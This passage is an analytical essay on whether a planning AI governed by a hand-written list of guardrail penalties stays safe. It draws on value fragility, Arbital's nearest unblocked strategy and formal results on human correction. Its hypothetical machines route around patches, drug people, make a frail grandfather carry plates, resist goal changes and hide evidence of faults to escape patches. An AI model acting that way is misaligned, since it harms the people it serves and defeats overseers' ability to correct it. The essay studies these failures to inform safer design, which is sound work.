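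Whether the planner depletes something unlisted therefore depends on the task and on what that thing competes with. A task is open-ended if the planner can still lower its cost by using more of something, as is true of many ordinary tasks. A robot whose cost is the number of minutes it takes to clear a table can nearly always save a few more seconds, often by skipping an unlisted precaution. It would stop to wipe a dripping bottle only if the drip might delay it or trigger a guardrail. A yes-or-no task such as filling the cauldron is also open-ended if the planner minimises average cost.

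This pressure does not affect unlisted things that do not compete with the task, and some of them improve as the work gets done. A cleaner kitchen, for example, also smells better. This cannot happen in the model, where everything people value draws on the same limited resources. That assumption seems too pessimistic for a kitchen but more reasonable for a planner that can spend money or control land and energy, since almost everything people value needs some of these.

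Real harms also have limits, so "arbitrarily bad" in the theorem should probably be read as "as bad as the planner's powers allow". The worst a robot clearing a table can do to the carpet is ruin it. If a planner that runs a chemical plant has an attribute missing from its list, the worst result might be ruined health for everyone living downwind. The harm from one gap could therefore differ enormously between the two planners, even if their lists were equally good.

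Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more hopeful results for a robot whose objective people keep updating and for one that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. But a fixed list of penalties isn't updated, and it doesn't require the robot to leave omitted attributes unchanged.

### Leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) suggests that value may not be fragile, one of several gaps she sees in the usual argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. She observes that Yudkowsky's examples all set one component of value to zero. We can learn little from them about smaller errors, which she thinks we should expect from a system that learns values from a large amount of data.

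Grace compares human values to faces. Programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, though faces could be called fragile in the sense that one without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, and Grace says a person writing down human values from memory might likewise leave out boredom. She guesses that writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning had shown what it could do.

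Grace also notes that people's values differ. If human values cover a region instead of a single point, a future run by a machine whose values fall within that region may be no worse than one run by somebody else. She cannot think of a concrete set of values that is close enough to human ones that a well-trained system might have it, but that would be an absolute disaster.

A simple calculation supports her. Suppose the cost a planner uses differs from the cost people would assign by at most ε for every plan. The error can make the planner's choice look better than it is by at most ε, and the best plan look worse than it is by at most ε. The planner's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best plan. As long as the error is small for every plan, this bound doesn't depend on how strong the search is.

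An omitted harm produces a different pattern of error. If people would assign a cost of 100 to a poisonous spill and the list contains no term for it, the written cost is right for every plan without a spill and wrong by 100 for every plan with one. If only one plan in a million causes a spill, the average error is 0.0001, which looks excellent in testing. But the bound depends on the largest error, not the average, and the planner might well pick that plan if spilling the poison saves time.

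Critics of the face analogy have raised a related problem for learned values. A planner looks for whatever scores best instead of producing typical examples, as a face generator does, and the image that scores highest on a face detector may not look like a human face. Defenders answered that nobody uses face generators this way, and that the most probable face such a model can generate looks normal. Both sides seem right about their own case. The detector is the closer comparison for a planner that minimises a cost, so supporting Grace's optimism about learned values would require evidence that their errors stay small even on the plans a search selects.

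Her argument supports the critics on hand-written guardrail terms. A designer listing everything a household robot must not do is much like the child drawing from memory.

### Machines that already grasp what people want

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has a different complaint about scenarios in which a machine follows its goal to a ridiculous conclusion. He thinks they all assume a machine that cannot check a plan against a huge number of contextual constraints. He proposes one that weighs thousands of "weak" constraints together, none of which has to hold in every case. People do something similar when they recognise a scene from a thousand small clues and notice at once if one is badly out of place. Such a machine would choose a monstrous plan only if most of its constraints failed at the same time and independently of one another.

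This argument is strong only if the constraints fail independently. If each has an even chance of missing what is wrong with a bad plan, 20 independent constraints will all miss it about once in a million times. A planner that compared a billion bad plans would still find roughly a thousand that got through. With a thousand independent constraints, it would find none. But if the machine learned all its constraints from the same body of experience, and nothing in that experience resembled the new plan, they might all miss the problem together. A thousand constraints would then give hardly more protection than one. Other considerations can also outweigh weak constraints.

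Loosemore says that the machines in the scenarios he criticises are so simple that failure was built into them. A planner with a few dozen hand-written penalties closely resembles those machines. His argument therefore supports building a richer machine rather than keeping the list of penalties short. The richer machine would also have to include the constraints in the cost function it minimises.

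Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asks whether researchers at MIRI should now think specifying human values is easier than they once thought. He points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, could identify which outcomes were good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person, at least in text. He expected that people could soon ask a successor that also handled images whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He does not think this would make an AI care about the answers, and he stresses that he is not accusing the researchers of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

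That last difficulty is smaller than it sounds for a planner, because the planner minimises whatever cost its designers install. They could add one guardrail term that uses a trained model to estimate whether people would object to the predicted outcome. If the model's estimates were good, this single term would cover wine on the carpet, a hot room and many other harms nobody had listed. Critics of Barnett have replied that the values that matter are those people would hold after long reflection, which nobody can obtain just by asking. This objection is serious if the aim is to decide the future of the galaxy, but ordinary opinions are probably enough for a term that only has to detect that people would hate a flooded workshop.

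Barnett's proposal still needs the world model to produce predictions that the judging model can read, including the details that people would object to. The judgements must also stay accurate on the strange plans that a strong search finds, where an average person might judge poorly too. If both conditions hold, the proposal may well be the best answer to value fragility, but it replaces the hand-written list with what a model has learned.

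### Is it enough to exclude disasters?

A defender of the hand-written list can reply that people will still choose the tasks, so the list only has to rule out the worst ways of doing them and doesn't have to describe a good future. For example, a designer can write a penalty for running people over without having a theory of boredom.

In the model, the possible loss from omissions depends on how far each omitted attribute could fall. Suppose that utility is a sum and that the planner could reduce omitted attribute k by at most d_k points. The omissions then reduce utility by at most the sum of all the d_k. With fifty unlisted harms of up to 2 points each, people could lose at most 100 points, which a machine's usefulness might justify. One unlisted disaster worth 10,000 points would be much harder to justify. An incomplete list can therefore be adequate, as long as everything missing from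 it is small.

This standard is much easier to meet than full coverage of human values, and value fragility does not refute it. It also helps that one penalty on human deaths covers fires, falls and poisonings. Criminal law is a partial precedent, because it lists offences without defining a good life. But unlike a planner, most people who obey the law also care about many things it leaves out.

The designers still have to know which omissions are large. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that people take their most basic values so much for granted that they don't imagine the alternatives that would horrify them. If he is right, some of the harms missing from a list will be serious ones that the designers never thought of. Some disasters also consist of losing something good, without any damage that an obvious penalty term would cover. A powerful planner with penalties only for death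 and injury could keep everybody alive, unhurt and locked indoors without incurring a penalty. To rule out such outcomes, the designers would have to add terms for freedom, company and variety, and their list of disasters would begin to resemble a list of values.

Small harms can also add up. A robot that wastes ten litres of water a day is a nuisance, but ten million of them waste a hundred million litres a day, and a designer who thinks about one kitchen at a time may never consider the total.

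The necessary length of the list depends on the planner's powers and on how far ahead it counts costs. Grace points out that drastic changes to the world are worthwhile only to a system that gives enough weight to the distant future, and that someone trying to win a timed game of chess should not spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. Designers can therefore use a shorter list if they limit the planner's reach and how far ahead it looks, but the planner will also be less useful.

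## What does the planner do when a harm is added to the list?

A designer who learns of an unlisted harm can add a penalty for it. If the penalty is large enough, the planner stops choosing the plan that caused the harm and carries out whichever plan now ranks best. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that this plan may closely resemble the forbidden one, with just enough changed to escape the penalty.

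### A machine for making people happy

The article describes a hypothetical machine whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, so its programmers give it more computing power. It can then consider more plans, and the one that best meets its goal is to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 for administering heroin, and the machine switches to giving people cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it plans research into a new drug that isn't on the schedule. Further penalties lead it to build a second machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to administer it, and then to plan an advertising campaign for the drug.

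After one more penalty, the planner goes back to helping landladies. But its abilities keep growing until the programmers can no longer change its goal if it resists. It then finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of natural opiates, and look after their twitching bodies.

The article's story is an easy case for the programmers. They notice the plans before the machine carries them out, and the machine doesn't deceive them or resist their changes until the end. Faster detection would therefore not have helped. They also have to avoid forbidding too much, since a penalty on giving people drugs without consent could shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

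The general pattern has four steps:

1. Under the utility function Uᵢ, the best plan the machine can find is Xᵢ, which people reject.
2. People write a penalty Pᵢ to exclude the bad plans and add it to Uᵢ, which gives a new function Uᵢ₊₁.
3. The best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ is Xᵢ*, which seems acceptable.
4. The set of plans the machine can find grows. The best plan is now Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but just outside the reach of Pᵢ, so people have to write another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁.

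For a planner that minimises a cost, the designers add the penalty as a positive number, so Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ + Pᵢ.

The new plan tends to resemble the old one because the penalty doesn't change what made the old one score well. Heroin scored well because it makes people feel happy, and cocaine does too. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* likewise points out that the forbidden behaviour probably had a high value under the original reward. But the word "nearest" can mislead, because a planner picks the best-scoring plan whether or not it resembles the forbidden one. The new plan will be similar only if plans like the forbidden one share its advantages.

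### Four more ways to clear a table

Take the table-clearing robot again, with a cost of 1 for each minute and 100 for each listed harm. So far the list covers only broken glass, so the robot prefers careful plan A, at 8 minutes, to plan B, which is faster but breaks a glass. Suppose its search now finds three more plans:

- In plan C, the robot throws the crockery away, which takes 4 minutes.
- In plan D, it hides the crockery, still dirty, in the linen cupboard, which takes 5 minutes.
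- In plan E, it gets a small child to carry everything to the kitchen, which takes 6 minutes.

No guardrail term covers any of these, so all three score better than plan A. Each time the designers see a plan they dislike, they add a patch, meaning a new or changed guardrail term.

| Latest addition to the list | Plans the robot can find | Plan it chooses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken glass | A to E | C | 4 |
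| Crockery in the bin | A to E | D | 5 |
| Dirty crockery in the linen cupboard | A to E | E | 6 |
| A child carrying crockery | A to E | A | 8 |
| No addition | A to F | F | 7 |

After three patches, the robot chooses plan A again. Strict prohibitions would have produced the same sequence.

If the set of plans is fixed and finite, this process must end. Suppose m unacceptable plans score better than the best acceptable one. Each patch that works removes at least one of them, so the designers need at most m patches, as long as no patch also penalises the acceptable plan. Here m is 3. In a realistic case m could be enormous, but one well-written patch can remove many plans at once.

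The last row shows what can happen when the set of plans grows. The manufacturer sends out an update that lets the robot consider asking people in other rooms for help. It finds plan F, in which it fetches the grandfather, who is recovering from a hip operation, and has him carry the plates. He walks slowly, so this takes 7 minutes. The latest patch mentions only children, so it doesn't apply to him, and plan F beats plan A by a minute.

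The robot may have cleared the table carefully every evening for months before the update. That record was evidence only about plans A to E, though the designers could reasonably have taken it as a sign that their list was working. Arbital raises the more general concern that developers have an incentive to remove the faults visible in today's system, and that this may do little to make a much more capable successor safe.

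The harm can grow even as the robot's gains shrink, so the smaller gains are little reassurance to the designers. Plan C saved 4 minutes compared with plan A, and the family lost a set of plates. Plan F saves only 1 minute compared with plan A, but it could leave the grandfather unable to walk.

A larger set of plans can also contain better ones, so it does not always bring a new harm. If the update had led the robot to a trolley that let it clear the table harmlessly in 5 minutes, the robot would have chosen the trolley over plan F, and nobody would have needed another patch. But the designers can no longer rely on what they learned from the old set, and plans that skip an unlisted precaution still tend to be faster.

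The robot could also ask before trying anything new, and the family would surely reject plan F. Arbital accepts that even the happiness story might end safely if the machine kept checking new kinds of plan with its users and letting them correct it, but advises against relying on this. Asking seems a sensible precaution for a household robot, but the robot must recognise which plans are new in a way that matters, and asking works less well if the robot does it so often that people stop reading the questions.

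### Why not write a broader penalty?

The designers in this example do their job poorly. Plans C and D both leave the crockery dirty or missing, so they could have excluded both plans by requiring clean crockery in its usual place. A penalty on the risk of injury would have covered both the child and the grandfather. LeCun prefers to penalise outcomes, which encourages terms like these, and designers who follow this approach well should need far fewer patches.

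Broader terms can also exclude harmless plans. A penalty on plans in which anyone but the robot carries crockery would exclude plans E and F, but the robot would then also avoid plans in which a healthy adult offers to help. The programmers in the happiness story broaden their penalties too, from heroin to psychoactive drugs in general, and from drugs the machine administers to those administered by other machines or people. The broader penalties still don't cover the brain's own opiates, since nobody administers those.

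Arbital uses the word "poisonous" to explain the difficulty. The boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated in terms of molecular biology, but the word feels simple because the human mind has already reduced this detail to a single scale that matters to people. An instruction such as "make people happy, but not in a weird, worthless way" feels simple for the same reason. With full coverage of human values, designers could give this one instruction and never need a patch.

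From the premise that human values are complex, the article concludes that neither a few patches nor a set of examples that people have labelled as bad is likely to convey them. This is less convincing for labelled examples than for patches, because GPT-4's judgements of outcomes suggest that a machine can learn a complicated boundary from a large amount of data. A designer who writes penalty terms by hand has to draw the boundary without the help of such learning.

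### When a patch is enough

According to Arbital, the problem is likely to recur only if three preconditions hold. One is that the machine searches for actions by their consequences, or by some other criterion that a similar action could also meet. A washing machine with a fixed programme doesn't do this, so if the manufacturer disables its hottest cycle, it won't look for another way to heat the clothes. A planner meets this precondition by definition.

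Another precondition is a rich domain, where the possible plans near the forbidden one are too many and too complicated for people to be sure they have described them all. Chemistry is rich in this sense, because nobody can check every chemical that might act like heroin. Noughts and crosses is not. If designers forbid a program to play in the centre square and worry that it will find another square that works almost as well, they can check all eight. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three, and each of the remaining squares on two, so no other square is equivalent. A computer can also go through every possible game, since there are fewer than 362,880.

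Many real machines fall between these cases. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to apply its world models to industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). For a small industrial process with a few valves, engineers might be able to describe every relevant setting. In health care, the alternatives to a forbidden treatment would include other drugs, other doses and other ways of persuading a patient to accept them.

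The remaining precondition is that the machine has no exact specification of what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for anyone to check every game, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches to specify which final positions count as wins. It might still need patches if it searched badly. In the article's hypothetical example, an early program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid this, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

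Exactness can also help with individual guardrails. If designers define one harm exactly and the world model predicts it accurately, the planner cannot escape that penalty term with a small change to the plan.

As evidence that the pattern occurs in practice, the article cites people who respond to a new law by barely complying with its wording, but it acknowledges that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. The case for the preconditions is therefore mainly theoretical, though it seems strong for a planner, because a planner's next choice follows directly from the costs.

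### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this in the article's comments but drew a different conclusion. He took such problems as reasons not to build an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He tends to say he doesn't expect them to be a problem, because any design that suffers from them is probably unworkable for many other reasons. He wrote that a system that maximises something and excludes some bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "looks totally doomed", so people are unlikely ever to build one. He expected reasonable developers mostly to explore designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons, rather than repair ones that obviously don't work.

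Christiano also suggested, as a charitable reading, that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may believe that sophisticated AI systems will not pursue explicitly represented goals. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* similarly observes that people often assume AI will be goal-directed without stating the assumption, which makes it hard to question.

The article's author had trouble finding a clear disagreement and proposed the question of whether advanced machines will search a rich space for the maximum of anything. The author thought they would, and expected Christiano to cite his alternative, the approval-directed agent, as a machine that would not. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, such an agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent chooses the action a that maximises V(a), the extent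 to which its operator would consider that action good after reflection.

This machine does take a maximum, as predicted, but its designers don't have to list the harms. If the robot's owner would disapprove of making the grandfather carry plates, plan F gets a low rating the first time the robot considers it, without a patch. The robot could still find an action that it wrongly expects its owner to like, so its safety depends on how accurate its estimates are, including for actions unlike any the owner has rated.

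Christiano's reply does not support a proposal that relies on explicit guardrail terms. He was relaxed about the problem because he thought sensible people would avoid such designs, but at least one leading researcher, LeCun, has argued for them. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook discussion in which LeCun said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives "without some safeguard terms in the objective". He added that designers would need a way to add new terms against bad behaviour they had not foreseen. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that people could teach the machine good behaviour without programming it, but in his 2022 design the guardrails belong to the part that cannot be trained.

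Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many caveats for designers to add them all to an objective. LeCun compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be so stupid. But brakes slow a car whatever made it go too fast, while a penalty covers only the harm it was written for, so a penalty on children carrying plates doesn't protect the grandfather.

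"Totally doomed" still seems too strong a description of every machine with guardrail terms. Christiano gave little argument for it in his comment, and he was discussing sophisticated systems, not a robot arm in a locked cage. LeCun's planner is designed to search by consequences, so a defender of his proposal would have to show that the machine's domain is small enough to check, or that the guardrail terms specify the important harms exactly. A limit on the force or speed of a robot's arm comes close to specifying a harm exactly, because engineers can measure both and the limit applies to every plan, but empathy, which LeCun also wants as a guardrail, is far from meeting that standard.

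## Can the list be repaired as faults appear?

Designers rarely get a machine right the first time, and they don't usually need to. The makers of the table-clearing robot wrote three patches before it behaved well, and then an update led it to make the grandfather carry plates. A critic would conclude that the planner will always find harms the list doesn't cover, but many engineers would see this as normal product development, in which people fix faults as they find them. They would next add a penalty for making frail people carry plates.

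### The turbojet argument

In March 2024 Lex Fridman asked Yann LeCun whether guardrails might have unintended consequences. LeCun agreed that they might, and said he expected neither a silver bullet nor a mathematical proof of safety (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He described "a very progressive, iterative design system" in which a machine will sometimes do something unexpected because a guardrail was wrong, and its designers will then correct the guardrail. He called it ridiculous to think that getting one slightly wrong would kill everybody.

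LeCun compares this with the turbojet, which runs at very high temperatures, sometimes for 20 hours at a time, and is reliable enough to take passengers halfway round the world on two engines. Engineers achieved this by fine-tuning the design over decades, not by discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He adds that the manufacturers have no separate safety group, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet", and concludes that AI needs no special provisions either. Elsewhere, he seems to have given regulators some of the credit. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a session at which he spoke, reports that he compared the risk to that of air travel, with its careful engineering and regulation.

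LeCun also expects progress to be gradual. He thinks the first machines with all the characteristics of human-level intelligence would be about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and that people would learn to write guardrails as they made the machines smarter. A weak planner finds few plans, so its faults should mostly be minor. If a robot can only push plates around, its designers learn about broken glass by losing some glasses. They have years of practice before they give it arms that could lift a person.

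Patches also carry over to every later version of the robot and every copy the company sells. If one robot breaks a family's glasses and the company adds a correct penalty for broken glass, that penalty can prevent the same accident in many other homes. The alternative is to require a complete list before anyone switches the robot on, a standard that few complicated machines have ever met.

This is a strong argument, but when engineers strengthen a turbojet blade that keeps cracking, the engine doesn't search through millions of other ways to run and pick one that their work failed to cover. A planner does something close to that, because it next chooses the lowest-cost plan that the patch still allows. LeCun's remark about better turbojets also depends on what "better" means. An engine that fails in flight is bad by any measure its makers use, but the robot that found the grandfather had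 improved by its written measure, from a cost of 8 to a cost of 7. Its owners would disagree and send it back, but only after the grandfather had carried the plates.

### When repeated correction provably helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give LeCun's view some formal support. In their model, a robot with a fixed and incomplete objective can eventually make people much worse off. They then let a person step in at intervals of length δ. Each time, the person looks at everything that has happened so far and either gives the robot a proxy objective, which may be new, or switches the robot off.

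Being able to intervene does not by itself guarantee a gain. According to Proposition 3, if the robot may behave as badly as the model allows, the best result a person can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately. The proof uses a robot that raises a listed attribute at a rate of ε and lowers an unlisted one at a rate of 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, it adds 0.01 to the first and takes 100 from the second in one unit of time. The proxy still rises, so the robot is meeting its stated objective. More frequent checks do not help, because a smaller ε makes the damage faster.

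Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find this result unsatisfying and rule out such robots by assuming efficiency. An efficient robot never makes a needless change. It moves to a state only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute more and at least one less. A system that recommends content could still reduce a website's diversity, but only if doing so increased advertising revenue or improved engagement.

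Theorem 3 covers a person who can list only J attributes. They choose the J with the highest sensitivities, meaning those where a little more of the shared resource helps people most, and there is no tie between the last attribute listed and the first left out. They set the proxy equal to their own utility with every unlisted attribute held at its present value. Then, among the states near the present one that an efficient robot can reach, any with a higher proxy score also has higher utility.

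This works because the robot moves resources from attributes where a unit is worth less to people to attributes where it is worth more. The gain is proportional to the size of the step, while the error from treating the sensitivities as constant grows with the square of the step size, so the gain exceeds the error if the step is small enough. The result also assumes that utility and the resource limit are smooth functions and that returns do not increase.

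Proposition 4 combines these steps. If the robot changes the world at a speed of at most v, the state moves by at most v × δ in the time δ between checks. Every period brings an improvement as long as that distance stays within the region where Theorem 3 holds and the person chooses the most sensitive attributes again at each check. A robot that works twice as fast therefore needs someone to check it twice as often to keep within the same distance.

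The recommendation system illustrates the rule. Under its sum-of-squares budget, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so people gain most from increasing whichever attribute has the lowest value. At the starting point of (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have sensitivities of 0.5, while diversity and well-being have sensitivities of about 0.07. The designer is therefore right to list revenue and engagement at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 20, all four sensitivities are 0.1. A designer who followed the rule would stop there, whereas the system with the fixed proxy continued past that point.

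The rule can also stop too early, because the guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. Suppose the site is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), with a utility of about 19.2. Revenue, engagement and diversity are tied. If the designer can list only two, the robot might take resources from the third instead of from well-being, so the designer has to stop at 19.2.

This differs from patching a guardrail list in several ways. The person in the model replaces the list at each check, while a designer usually adds terms and keeps the old ones. That leaves the designer better off, since nothing limits the list to J terms. But an ordinary planner may not be efficient, since it may spill the wine even when an equally quick plan would not. The theorem also covers only small steps, and a planner that finds a new kind of plan can switch to it in one large step.

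### What the guarantee asks of people

The person in the model sees the value of every attribute, including those not on the list. A real designer would struggle to do this, because the attributes most likely to be missing from a list are often the hardest to observe. The designer of the recommendation system left out community well-being because it was so hard to measure, yet the rule for repairing the list requires the designer to know when well-being has run low.

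The person must also know what matters most at the moment. In one way this is easier than writing down all human values, because people can often name their most urgent problem even if they could never list everything they care about. For example, a family that comes home to a sweltering room knows to fix the heat. But nobody can rank an attribute they have never thought of and whose loss they have not yet noticed.

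Repairs to the list must also come in time. A website changes over days or weeks, so a weekly review might be enough. A household robot can drop a tray of glasses in half a second, which is too fast for anyone to rewrite its cost function. For harms this fast, the correction has to come before the action, so somebody or something has to check the plan first.

Finally, people must remain able to edit the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this key to their solution and say that the robot must not hinder a person who wants to adjust its proxy. LeCun (2023) seems to conflict with this requirement by calling guardrails "immutable" in lecture slides, but the next year he told Fridman that designers would correct them. The two statements are compatible if the machine cannot change its guardrails but its makers can. The makers would then need a way to change the guardrails that the planner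 can neither use nor block.

A planner could interfere with this process without any drive to protect itself. Suppose the robot plans a month of dinners at once. Its world model predicts that if the designers find dirty crockery in the linen cupboard, they will send a patch that makes every later dinner take longer. A plan that hides the crockery where nobody looks then scores better overall. A robot that plans one dinner at a time has no such reason to hide anything, so designers could avoid the problem by keeping the planning period short. They could also penalise concealment, but they would have to define it.

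### Learning the rule behind the patches

Each patch also contains some information about what else its author would dislike, and Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests using it. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and somebody forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and more patches follow for other colours. Armstrong proposes treating the patches as examples and having the robot learn what they have in common, presumably that it shouldn't break vases. He notes that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in every place and light.

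In a harder example, the robot learns not to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings or obey drunk people. Armstrong would like it to infer from rules like these that it also shouldn't imprison small children, but he doesn't claim that it would. He leaves open whether a set of patches could be rich enough for a machine to work out most of the other patches people would want, and whether it might instead learn to manipulate the person who supplies them.

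Readers of the post disagreed about how far such learning would generalise. One argued that neural networks tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward a machine by pressing a button, "get them to press the button" may be simpler than whatever they meant to reward. A third doubted that anyone would write such narrow patches, since a child scolded for breaking a white vase in a shop doesn't conclude that breaking the blue ones is allowed.

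Armstrong's idea could help the table-clearing robot. From its penalties for broken glass, discarded crockery, hidden crockery and a child carrying plates, it might learn to keep the crockery usable and to spare vulnerable people from heavy work. It would then avoid making the grandfather carry plates, without needing another patch. But the penalty for a child carrying plates fits equally well with the overly broad rule that only the robot may carry plates. Because patches record only what people reject, the robot would also need examples of what people accept to tell the two rules apart.

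Learned patches would probably make the fault recur less often, perhaps much less often, but they would not end the pattern by themselves. The planner would minimise the learned penalty, so it would choose a fast plan wherever the learned rule wrongly approved one. As with a trained model that judges outcomes, the result depends on whether the errors stay small on the plans that a search selects. The designers would also have to give up LeCun's rule that training cannot change the guardrails. In a later comment, someone who appears to be Armstrong describes his post as an old one he no longer really agrees with, but he does not explain why.

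### What happened to real lists

A comment under Armstrong's post mentions a real case of this kind of patching. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, a rule change blocked one strategy and the program found a similar one. This is a single second-hand case, but human institutions have much fuller records of people trying to get around lists of rules, and some of the best come from drug law.

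Before 2016, Britain controlled drugs by adding them to a schedule according to their molecular structure and the evidence of harm. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) describes how, while officials prepared the evidence against one compound, underground chemists altered the molecule slightly to make another that the controls did not cover. From November 2011 the government could issue temporary orders while it gathered evidence, but officials still had to identify the particular compound. The Home Office's Forensic Early Warning System reported for 2015/16 that the law covered over 500 of these new substances and that many more remained outside it.

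The pattern continues across Europe, where authorities reported 50 new substances for the first time in 2025, about one a week, according to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2026), which now monitors 1,050. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) says that producers follow a "reactive replacement strategy", switching to other precursor chemicals and selling newer drugs to evade controls. Chemists are searching for the nearest unblocked strategy, much as a planner does.

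Substitution can happen without any wish to evade a rule. After bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics and till receipts, became notorious for imitating the hormone oestrogen, some manufacturers replaced it with bisphenol S. They wanted a chemical that would do the same job, so they chose one with a similar molecule, and laboratory studies have since found that it can imitate oestrogen too. These manufacturers resemble a planner more closely than the drug chemists do, because a planner also selects whatever actions still achieve its objective, without any aim of outwitting its designers.

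In May 2016 the United Kingdom tried a much broader patch, the Psychoactive Substances Act, which bans the production and supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Exemptions include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. One aim was to end what the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) calls a game of "cat and mouse". LeCun used the same phrase to reassure Fridman, predicting that other AI systems would counter any that people used for harm, but this is reassuring only if people can withstand the harm when those countermeasures fail.

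The first three rows of this table come from the Home Office and the last from Deen and colleagues.

| Measure | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used a new substance in the past year | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
| New substances found by a Welsh testing project in 12 months | 128 | 73 |
| Substances that FEWS identified in the UK for the first time | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |
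| Recorded deaths in which tests found a new substance, over three years | 91 | 202 |

The ban ended most open selling. Police forces reported that 31 specialist shops had closed and another 332 retailers had stopped selling the substances. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use in prisons continued or rose. The Home Office concludes that the Act achieved most of its main aims, but warns that nobody can prove how much of the change the Act caused, because it applied to the whole country at once.

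The deaths are harder to interpret. The increase from 91 to 202 is 122%, not the 222% that Deen and colleagues report, and deaths from other drugs rose by only 8% over the same period. Synthetic cannabinoids account for much of the rise, while detections of new stimulants in the dead fell from 36 to 8. Yet The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* cites official statistics showing that deaths from new substances halved, from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017. The two sets of figures cover different periods, and neither clearly shows whether the ban worked.

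The deaths are less relevant to guardrail lists than they seem, because most of the harm after 2016 came from people who broke the law, and a planner cannot break its own cost function. The British evidence on whether the broad definition left gaps is more relevant, and it is fairly encouraging. The single general rule covered substances that more than 500 separate entries had missed. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was exempt as a medicine, or that it was not psychoactive at all. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in the cases before it, and by late 2018 the government had not needed to amend the list of exemptions.

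However, the general rule works because laboratories test the substances and judges settle disputes. A guardrail term has to score every predicted outcome the planner compares, with no judge to consult. New substances also kept appearing. The Home Office suggests producers still had a reason to avoid the older schedule, because its penalties were heavier. In 2017 the average prison sentence for supplying a substance under the new Act was 8 months, against 15 to 45 months for production and supply offences under the old one. Designers could make the same mistake with weights. If a planner faced a penalty of 100 for each listed harm and only 5 for anything else people disliked, it would avoid the listed harms and cause one of the others whenever that saved more than 5 elsewhere in its objective.

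The planner can also search much faster than a chemist, who has to make a compound and find buyers for it before learning whether it works. But a manufacturer can send a patch to all its robots overnight, while a parliament may take years to change a law. The drug cases show that narrow entries encourage close substitutes and that a broader rule can help, but not whether repairs would keep up with the search when both are fast.

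### Small faults and slow upgrades

Repair works best when people notice a fault while the damage is small and they can still undo it. Broken plates meet this condition. The grandfather's hip may not. A cleaning product that slowly damages the family's lungs doesn't meet it either, because nobody would connect the illness with the robot until years after it had started using the product. If the first instance of a harm is already a disaster, people learn what to patch too late to prevent it.

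Designers can run a planner without letting it act, look at the plan it chooses and patch the list before anyone gets hurt. LeCun could fairly add this to his argument. Designers might find the faults involving the dirty crockery, the child and the grandfather in an afternoon. The method fails if the world model does not predict the harm, or predicts it in a form that people cannot read. People can also miss a harm that looks like an innocent detail of a long plan. But the method would catch many faults with little effort, so a company would have little excuse for skipping it.

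The other condition is that designers patch faults as fast as the planner's search can reach new ones. Suppose each upgrade brings ten new kinds of fault within the planner's reach, and the designers find and patch six before the next upgrade. Four remain, and after ten upgrades there are forty. If the designers can patch twelve, they can clear all ten each time. Broad terms and learned rules help because one patch then deals with several faults. In Europe, the number of new drugs reported each year rose from 48 in 2011 to 101 in 2014 and then fell back to about 50, so a contest like this does not have to keep accelerating, though that one has not ended.

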